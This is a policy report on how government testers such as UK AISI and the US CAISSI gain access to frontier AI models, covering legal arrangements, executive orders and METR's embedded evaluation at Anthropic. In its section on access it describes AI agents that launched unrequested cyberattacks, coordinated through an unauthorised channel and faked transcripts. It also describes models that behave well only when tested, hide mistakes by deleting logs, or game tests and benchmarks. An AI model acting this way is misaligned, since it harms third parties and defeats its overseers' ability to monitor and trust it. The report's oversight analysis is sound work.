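# Government technical staff inside frontier AI development and their influence on model design

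## Which government specialists work with AI developers, and at what stage

Several governments employ scientists and engineers who test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer typically hands over a model under a voluntary contract, and the government staff attack it and measure what it can do. The company then decides how to respond. The two best-known testing bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small centre in the US Commerce Department, which took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Neither is a regulator, and neither can order a company to change a model or withhold it from release.

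The case for such work rests on two claims. The first is that staff who see a model while the company is still building it find harmful behaviour earlier than a regulator who waits for reports and finished products. Testing this requires knowing when the staff found a flaw, when the company fixed it, and when anybody else would have noticed it. The second is that government staff can turn a model towards public needs that the company would have neglected, such as those of a benefits office or the speakers of a small language. Evidence for this would be changes that the company had little commercial reason to make itself. Both claims depend on when the staff get to see the model, because a developer can change some things cheaply at any time and others only before an expensive training run begins.

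### How a developer builds a model

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first training run, the developer's computers feed it enormous amounts of text and code and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The run takes weeks or months and uses a large share of the company's best chips. An outsider might still influence one design decision, the choice of training data. If testers found that the previous model gave real help with growing a dangerous virus, the developer could filter papers on the subject out of the next model's data. The finding has to arrive before the run starts, because removing knowledge from a finished model is much harder and few companies would repeat the run. A government finding at this stage therefore mostly changes the tested model's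 successor.

The network that comes out of this run is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good answers, has people or other models grade its attempts, and rewards it for solving tasks that a computer can check. Much of what users take to be a model's character, including which requests it refuses, comes from this stage. Outside findings could most obviously influence the decision about which requests the model should refuse.

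A chemistry test from October 2026 provides an example of such a finding. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds. Models that recognised a question as risky still answered it in most cases, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A developer who wanted to act on that result would have to change how post-training teaches a model to weigh risk against benefit.

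The developer then builds safeguards around the trained model. A common one is a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer still has to decide which subjects it covers and how suspicious a request must look before it is blocked. A stricter setting stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate users, such as biology students. Engineers can retrain a classifier without changing the model, so this is one of the quicker things to fix. Safeguards also complicate testing, because the model needs to be tested with and without them. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that developers frequently give the US centre models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its staff can then measure what the model alone could do for an attacker, but they need a test with the safeguards switched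 on to learn whether those would stop the attacker.

A company uses a model internally before releasing it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. This internal deployment matters much more than it used to, because employees now use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. UK AISI raised this in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. According to the letter, companies are "now using AI to build their next models", and the evidence suggests that this speeds up development.

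At this stage, an outsider's finding could change how much freedom the model has inside the company: whether it can reach the internet, which passwords it holds, and how much of its work a person or a monitoring program reviews. Engineers can tighten those settings quickly, but it is hard for outsiders to find out that they need tightening, since there is no product to buy and test. Even an assessor with unusually deep access may be unable to publish what it learns. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, carries a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

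At the last stage, release, the company decides whether to offer the model to everybody, to a list of vetted customers first, or to nobody, and whether to publish the weights so that others can run it. A government finding can still delay the launch or shorten the list of customers. Publishing the weights is the only step a company cannot reverse, because anybody may have copied the files and removed the safeguards. If the model stays on the company's own servers, the company can still correct it, and the US centre's agreements provide for further tests after launch.

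In practice, these stages overlap, as developers post-train many versions of a model and employees use early ones while the work continues. The order still matters for planning government work. A team that receives a nearly finished model two weeks before launch might be able to influence the classifiers and the terms of release. It can change the model's own refusals if the company is willing to delay the launch. It cannot change the training data, which the company settled months earlier.

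### The government bodies

The UK moved first, when Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister. Its website says that it researches the capabilities and effects of advanced AI, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. It also has the more ambitious aim of working with developers and others "to affect how AI is developed". By its own description, UK AISI therefore has to change models, as well as measure them, to succeed.

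The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and offered other countries its expertise. It also committed the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

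The Biden administration announced the American centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, in keeping with President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Its work has remained testing under all three names, and it is the industry's main federal contact for testing, joint research and good practice, with an emphasis on national security. Edwards reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its staff can test in classified settings and draw on specialists from other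 agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The US centre for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. That implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The report calls the American centre "tiny". If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, an assumed but not extravagant figure, $10 million pays for forty people and leaves nothing for computing. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre is meant to test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

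Its leadership has also been unsteady. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime, and he was still doing both jobs in November. By August the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and Congress had begun to ask why. The administration also plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the centre has only a few dozen staff, as estimated above, their departure would be a serious loss of experience, whatever the motive.

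The US Energy Department has some of the expertise that matters most. Three of its 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the department. The NNSA is responsible for the weapons stockpile, preventing nuclear proliferation and the navy's ship reactors. AI testing is a sideline for the agency, so its budget of more than $20 billion a year doesn't indicate how much work it does on AI.

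The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) matters to developers because much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is classified, so a company cannot write the grading criteria for its own test. For this reason, Anthropic has worked with the NNSA on a classifier for nuclear questions. Contractors run nearly all the national laboratories for the Department of Energy, so most of the scientists there do government work without being government employees.

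Comparable bodies elsewhere are younger and mostly small. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all set up AI safety institutes in 2024, Canada's with C$50 million over five years. The European Union's AI Office, also from 2024, differs in that it enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines.

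### Inside, alongside and outside

The AI Office works from outside AI developers. A regulator in that position relies on the developer's legal duty to keep records, report serious incidents and answer questions, backed by penalties. Outside work can still be highly technical. The AP report draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. However, crash tests require a finished car, and an AI regulator that tests only products on sale will likewise learn nothing from its own tests about a model that the company uses in-house.

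Government staff work alongside a developer when the two sides agree to do a job together, as in the American centre's evaluations and UK AISI's research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The DualChem partnership follows the same pattern, although Scale AI builds tests for models and is not a frontier developer. These staff can see a model before release, which an outside regulator usually cannot. They can also set part of the agenda. According to Scale's head of policy, the government side picked chemistry for DualChem. The weakness is that the company decides when to hand over a model and which version the testers get.

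Government specialists work inside an AI developer when they have a standing place in the company and keep their access from one model to the next without a new invitation. A week of tests in the company's offices would not qualify. Nuclear power plants have long had resident inspectors, government employees who work at the plant they supervise, and large banks have a similar arrangement. For AI, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the fullest description of what the position should offer. Embedded evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's, could observe every stage from the first training run onwards, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy the model, and talk directly to staff.

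As of early December 2026, no government or frontier developer has announced that a government employee holds such a place at a developer. The existing places have gone to private organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access, and named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

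Political commitments so far have also stopped short of placing government staff inside AI developers. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but not to admit civil servants. Burnham came closer on 30 November, when he told the parliamentary committee that independent experts should check developers' work, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". He did not say who would employ them, and the idea remains a proposal. Funding may help determine whether embedded evaluators come from government or the private sector. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for embedded evaluation. Their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, forty times CAISSI's allocation.

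There may be undisclosed arrangements. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a White House process with AI companies that could influence how they develop advanced models, and many of its details remain confidential. A government scientist could therefore be based at one of the laboratories, though that would be a little surprising, since companies and governments have readily publicised much weaker forms of cooperation.

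## Choosing the legal arrangement

No agency has published a contract for placing a civil servant inside a frontier developer, so planners have to adapt arrangements written for other purposes. These range from a memorandum that either side can drop to federal research agreements with detailed rules about inventions. For each one, a planner needs to know who employs and directs the staff, what they may see, who owns the results and who can end the arrangement. The last question is easy to neglect at the start, while relations are good, but it becomes important once the staff have found something that would delay a launch.

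### American testing agreements

Under a testing agreement, the company gives government staff a model to test and report on, and nobody changes employer. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed the first two agreements, memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could go back on its commitment to provide models without breaching a contract.

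Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the older partnerships continued under updated memoranda. The 2024 agreements covered safety risks in general, whereas NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* concentrates on national security and on understanding "the state of international AI competition". Any changes to the companies' products remain voluntary. The narrower purpose matters for the claim that government staff can turn models towards public needs, because a tester who noticed that a model gave poor advice about disability benefits would struggle to fit that finding into a national security evaluation.

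The centre had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. That pace doesn't leave such a small body much time for each model. Its access to models without their usual safeguards suits this kind of work, and in classified tests staff can use secret material without showing it to the company. However, neither NIST announcement mentions access to training data, oversight of internal deployment or a permanent place for government staff at the company.

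The announcements also leave open who owns the results. Under American law, what federal employees write as part of their job has no copyright, but they commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. An agency may therefore be free to publish a test score but not the transcript that explains it. It would be sensible for the agency and the company to agree at the outset what the agency may publish and how many days the company has to object.

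The testers work for the Commerce Department, which would ordinarily direct them. However, officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer that hands over an unreleased model has good reason to ask who else will see the findings, so an agreement should name the offices that may receive them.

### The UK's memoranda

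The British government, through UK AISI's parent department, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three are voluntary and non-binding. They cover more than the American agreements because they combine work on AI security with plans for using the companies' technology in public services and the wider economy.

This breadth helps the institute because a company that wants good relations with the British government has a reason to keep cooperating with its testers. It could also weaken the testers' position, since a minister who hopes to announce a new data centre or a chatbot for public services will not welcome a dispute over a test result. An agency copying the British approach would do better to put testing in a separate document with its own signatory and termination terms.

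UK AISI has a similar arrangement with Google DeepMind. The two signed a separate research memorandum in December 2025, under which the company shares its models, data and ideas, and the two publish jointly. Topics include how to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and how a model can harm a user's wellbeing while technically following instructions. The institute's researchers remain civil servants, and the company's remain its employees. The two sides choose research questions together, which gives the government more influence over research than testing a finished model would.

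Joint publication also gives the company a say in what is published. That is reasonable for a paper on research methods, but it would be a poor way to publish a finding that a particular model is dangerous. The institute can reserve the right to publish its own test results independently, but it has little leverage if a company objects, because it cannot legally compel a developer to provide a model.

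### Research agreements and the national laboratories

Since 1986, American federal laboratories have had a more formal option, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a laboratory and a company agree on a specific piece of research. The laboratory can provide staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company, while the company can contribute money as well as staff. NIST, which counts as a federal laboratory, has used CRADAs for members of its AI safety consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations.

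The ownership rules are the main reason to choose this arrangement. If a government laboratory and a developer build a classifier together and the laboratory's employees invent part of it, the developer can choose an exclusive licence to that invention for an agreed field of use. The government can still use the invention for its own purposes without paying. The laboratory can also withhold commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years. A developer will share more on these terms than under a memorandum that is vague about ownership and confidentiality. But a safety finding withheld for the full five years would be published after the model's useful life had ended.

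A CRADA is also a plausible way for the Commerce Department to put its own scientists on a developer's premises. The law allows a laboratory to provide personnel to its partner, and those scientists could remain government employees under government direction. But they would be there to do the research in the agreement, so a scientist whose agreement covers biological misuse has no right of access to the team that decides how much freedom a model gets inside the company. Widening the work requires amending the agreement, and either side can usually end the agreement by giving notice.

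A developer that partners with an Energy Department laboratory may have to deal with both the department and the contractor that employs the scientists. The parties can use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), or the developer can pay the laboratory to do a job. Paying the laboratory suits a narrow technical task, but it makes the developer a customer, which is awkward if the laboratory is also supposed to judge the developer's model.

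When the relevant knowledge is secret, as with nuclear weapons, it is easier to give government scientists with clearance access to the model than to share the secrets with the company. The scientists test the model privately, then send the company scores or other information that they can release. Even transferring a model's weights to a government site is feasible, as OpenAI showed in 2025 when it installed a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the three nuclear weapons laboratories share. The company gets results it could not have produced itself, but it may have to act on them without seeing the reasons behind them. Anthropic's nuclear classifier came out of such a partnership.

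### Lending people

One way to put a government scientist inside a company is a secondment, in which the scientist keeps their government job, works for the company for a year or two, and then returns. The best-known American law for secondments, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, does not cover for-profit companies, which include public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. It covers state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain nonprofits, and allows assignments of up to two years, with a possible extension of two more.

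Under the Act, a university computer scientist can therefore join CAISI, but CAISI cannot send its scientists to a company such as Anthropic. A federal scientist may be able to reach a developer indirectly through a nonprofit, which qualifies if one of its principal functions is providing research, advice or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. If an evaluator such as METR met that test, a federal scientist could join it on secondment and work in its team at a developer. The developer would have to agree and the parties would have legal questions to settle, but this would still be quicker than waiting for Congress to change the law.

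The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has broader powers. Through its Public-Private Talent Exchange, it can send its civilian employees to companies and bring in company employees. Assignments last from three months to two years and can be extended to a total of four years. The home employer keeps paying the employee, and either organisation can end the assignment at any time. Visiting company employees may not do work that only government officials should do, or see non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their own firm. The law covers only the Defense Department, so a Commerce Department scientist cannot use it.

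Even where the law permits secondments, they suit learning better than supervision. The company directs the visitor's daily work, so it could assign them to a harmless project or end the placement after an uncomfortable question. The confidentiality terms determine what the visitor may report to the government. A government that wants an inspector should therefore not use a secondment. British departments can second staff to private companies by ordinary agreement, but they face the same problem.

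Company executives have also taken roles in government. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. As part-time officers they could keep their company jobs while advising the Army on technology. This arrangement may help the Army buy and use software, but it doesn't help the government learn about the companies' models, and if anything the companies learn about the government.

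### The June 2026 order and the unpublished review

All of these arrangements depend on two organisations finding a reason to work together. In 2026 the White House tried to create a more regular review for the most capable models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary procedure for reviewing the models that scored high enough.

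Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early, for instance to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government also helps to choose those partners. It shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of seeing the full results for its own model. The order states explicitly that it creates no licensing power.

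BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, from May, allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pressed for 14. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials to be consulted. That is a modest role for the department that holds the existing testing agreements. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, wanted to base the work at the civilian centre and put secret findings in a confidential annex. He suggested that the NSA could keep its own private test and let anybody submit a model to it.

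Neil Chilson, another critic, pointed out that the NSA has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and officials have none for giving their views on trusted partners. A company could therefore wait well beyond 30 days without anyone breaking the rules. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that most laboratory staff lack security clearances. If the threshold is secret, the researchers training a model may not know whether the review applies to it. He also doubted that the intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer.

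Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August, but they did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meeting or had heard about it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers state-of-the-art closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that present a national security risk. A source familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. "National security risk" also sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the June order, though it is hard to be sure without the text.

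The review comes late in development, when outsiders can change little beyond the safeguards and the terms of release. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. One reported provision could still matter a lot for internal deployment. Submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access records, and the company's own employees would face limits on using them. If officials enforced those limits, a developer could not freely use a new model to build the next one while the government was still testing it.

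It is also unclear who directs the reviewers. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that the national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were leading the work together. This makes it harder for a company to know whose approval counts and for the staff to know who will defend an unwelcome finding.

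Smaller developers and those that publish their weights complained that they did not know what to expect. Semafor noted before the August meeting that companies outside it could face a difficult choice about joining a review whose terms they had not seen. Some developers of open-weight models told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit their models. They could avoid a burden that falls on their larger rivals, but they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

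The seal of approval seems the more serious of these worries, and it is fairly easy to address. The government could publish the criteria, accept any model that meets them and forbid companies to advertise the result. It could do all of this without revealing the test questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, had a more basic objection to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work."

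Formally, a developer can refuse the review or withdraw from it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a security risk. Two government interventions in June support her view, and companies will consider them when deciding whether to volunteer. The Commerce Department used an export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

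### The White House accord

On 29 September, eight weeks after the August briefing, the administration turned to the companies' own controls when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord covers present-day AI despite its title. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies that had testing agreements in May.

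The text consists of a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduced most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

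Outside evaluators have a limited role under the commitments. The company chooses the evaluator and designs the controls, and the evaluator checks whether they work as the company intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The commitments do not specify what the evaluator may see, how long the access lasts or whether anybody outside the company will read the report. A company could choose a government body as its evaluator but does not have to.

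None of the commitments carries a deadline or a penalty, and the accord names nobody to enforce them. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted companies to police themselves, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Those involved disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

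The White House has set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice with the six companies, and some form of enforcement may follow. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. A similar body for American stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, can fine or expel its members. It has that power because federal law requires most brokers to join. An AI equivalent that companies could leave at will would be much weaker.

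### Matching the arrangement to the aim

For a first project, a testing agreement is probably the best choice. It is quick to sign, staff keep their current employer, and both sides can learn whether they work well together before negotiating rights to inventions or building access. The agency should still get in writing which versions of a model it will receive and how early, which offices may see the results, and what it may publish if the company objects.

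Continuing supervision is the hardest aim to meet because the developer can withdraw from any existing arrangement. A binding contract would help if it covered several successive models and required long notice before either side could end it. The agency could also insist on keeping access until the developer had answered any open findings. Only legislation could place government staff inside the company without its consent.

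| Aim | Most suitable arrangement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quick safety tests | Testing agreement | The company decides when to hand over a model and can stop doing so |
| Joint research | CRADA in the US; research memorandum in the UK | A CRADA ties staff to the agreed research; a memorandum binds nobody |
| Use of classified knowledge | Partnership with a national laboratory, or a testing agreement that allows classified work | The company may have to act on findings without seeing the reasons for them |
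| Continuing supervision | Binding contract covering several models, or a new law | No frontier developer has announced such a contract with a government, and a law would take time |

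## Deciding what staff may see, and when

Any agreement an agency signs has to define "access to the model". This could range from a week with the public chatbot to a desk among the researchers who train the next version. With deeper access, government staff can find harmful behaviour they would otherwise miss, but the company has to share more confidential information and commit more of its employees' time.

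### From the public product to the people who built it

Anyone can test the public product. This shows what an ordinary user can get, including harmful answers that appear after repeated rephrasing, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do without safeguards. If a classifier blocks every question about growing viruses, testers learn that the classifier caught their questions, but not how well the model would have answered. With the safeguards removed, they may find that the model can guide a novice through the process. That matters because somebody may later get around the classifier or steal the weights.

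A finished model may behave well only when it seems to be under test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Unfinished versions help to expose it. Suppose a version from the middle of post-training deletes a log file to hide a mistake, and the final version doesn't. Testers with only the final version would record a pass, but testers with both can ask what training happened in between and try the final version in situations that look less like a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research made a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its main example was the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it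 arose much earlier in development.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can reveal cheating that the answer hides. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The program would pass the tests, but the reasoning might show that the model planned this. A government can reasonably ask to see the raw reasoning, since four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already shown it to an outsider. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

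Access to training data and methods helps staff decide how far to trust a good test result. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Ajeya Cotra of METR warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. Staff who can search the training data can look for scenarios that resemble the tests. They might discover that a model has learned to pass the tests but would still deceive people in other situations.

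Staff could know everything about a model's training and still not know what happens when many copies of it work on the company's own computers. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they sent each other over 70,000 messages through an unauthorised board, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the transcripts METR examined, 7% were fake, so an investigator who trusted the agents' own records would have been misled.

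Access to internal deployment also lets staff see the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A government team that tests a model in its own basic harness may therefore underestimate what the model can do inside the company.

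Finally, employees know things that no log contains. A log can show that a model changed the code for training its successor, but not whether anybody still checks such changes. Interviews also provide competing explanations. When METR asked Anthropic's staff why research had sped up, one said hiring was probably the biggest factor, which METR could hardly have learned from the models. Employees can be loyal to their employer or mistaken, so interviews work best when government staff can check the answers against records.

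An agency that can't get access to everything should choose according to the harm it worries about. To test for misuse by criminals or terrorists, staff can get most of what they need from a model with its safeguards removed. If the worry is that a model might act against its developer, I would put the model's raw reasoning and the internal deployment records well ahead of the training data.

### How long before release

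Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many days its testers get with each model. The clearest official figure is the 30-day limit in the American order of June 2026, and officials reportedly want to receive models close to launch. A month is enough to run existing tests but probably too short to investigate a surprising result, wait for the company to fix the problem and test the fix.

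Sometimes a developer doesn't share a model at all. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. In December the Foreign Office told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Both can be true, since the institute could test most leading models and miss one, so the Foreign Office's statement doesn't guarantee that any particular model will be tested.

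The date of access also limits what a finding can change without great expense:

| When staff get access | What the company can still change cheaply | What has become expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first training run | Which data go into the model | Very little |
| During post-training | Which requests the model refuses; which behaviour earns a reward | Removing knowledge from the first run |
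| When employees start using the model | Its passwords, internet access and monitoring | Habits it learned in post-training |
| A few weeks before launch | Classifiers and the list of first customers | The model's own behaviour, unless the launch moves |
| After launch | Classifiers and limits on accounts | Anything in weights the company has published |

An agency that can examine a model only twice should ask to do so when the developer's employees start using it and again a few weeks before launch. The first examination leaves time for more post-training, and the second shows whether that training worked.

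### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented trial of deep access by outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such access because he had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Outside access was the first step of his plan to slow AI progress, because companies are unlikely to trust each other to slow down if nobody can check.

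Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison works for daily access but less well for authority, since a bank supervisor represents a public body with legal powers and the bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave.

The terms followed on 15 October. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders would see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. The company also promised a proposal by 15 December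 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

These terms improved on earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

### What METR found

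In its assessment of 5 November, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The work ran from 12 August, before Amodei's proposal, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI. Most testers start with the models themselves, but according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased ones, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

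Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

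METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

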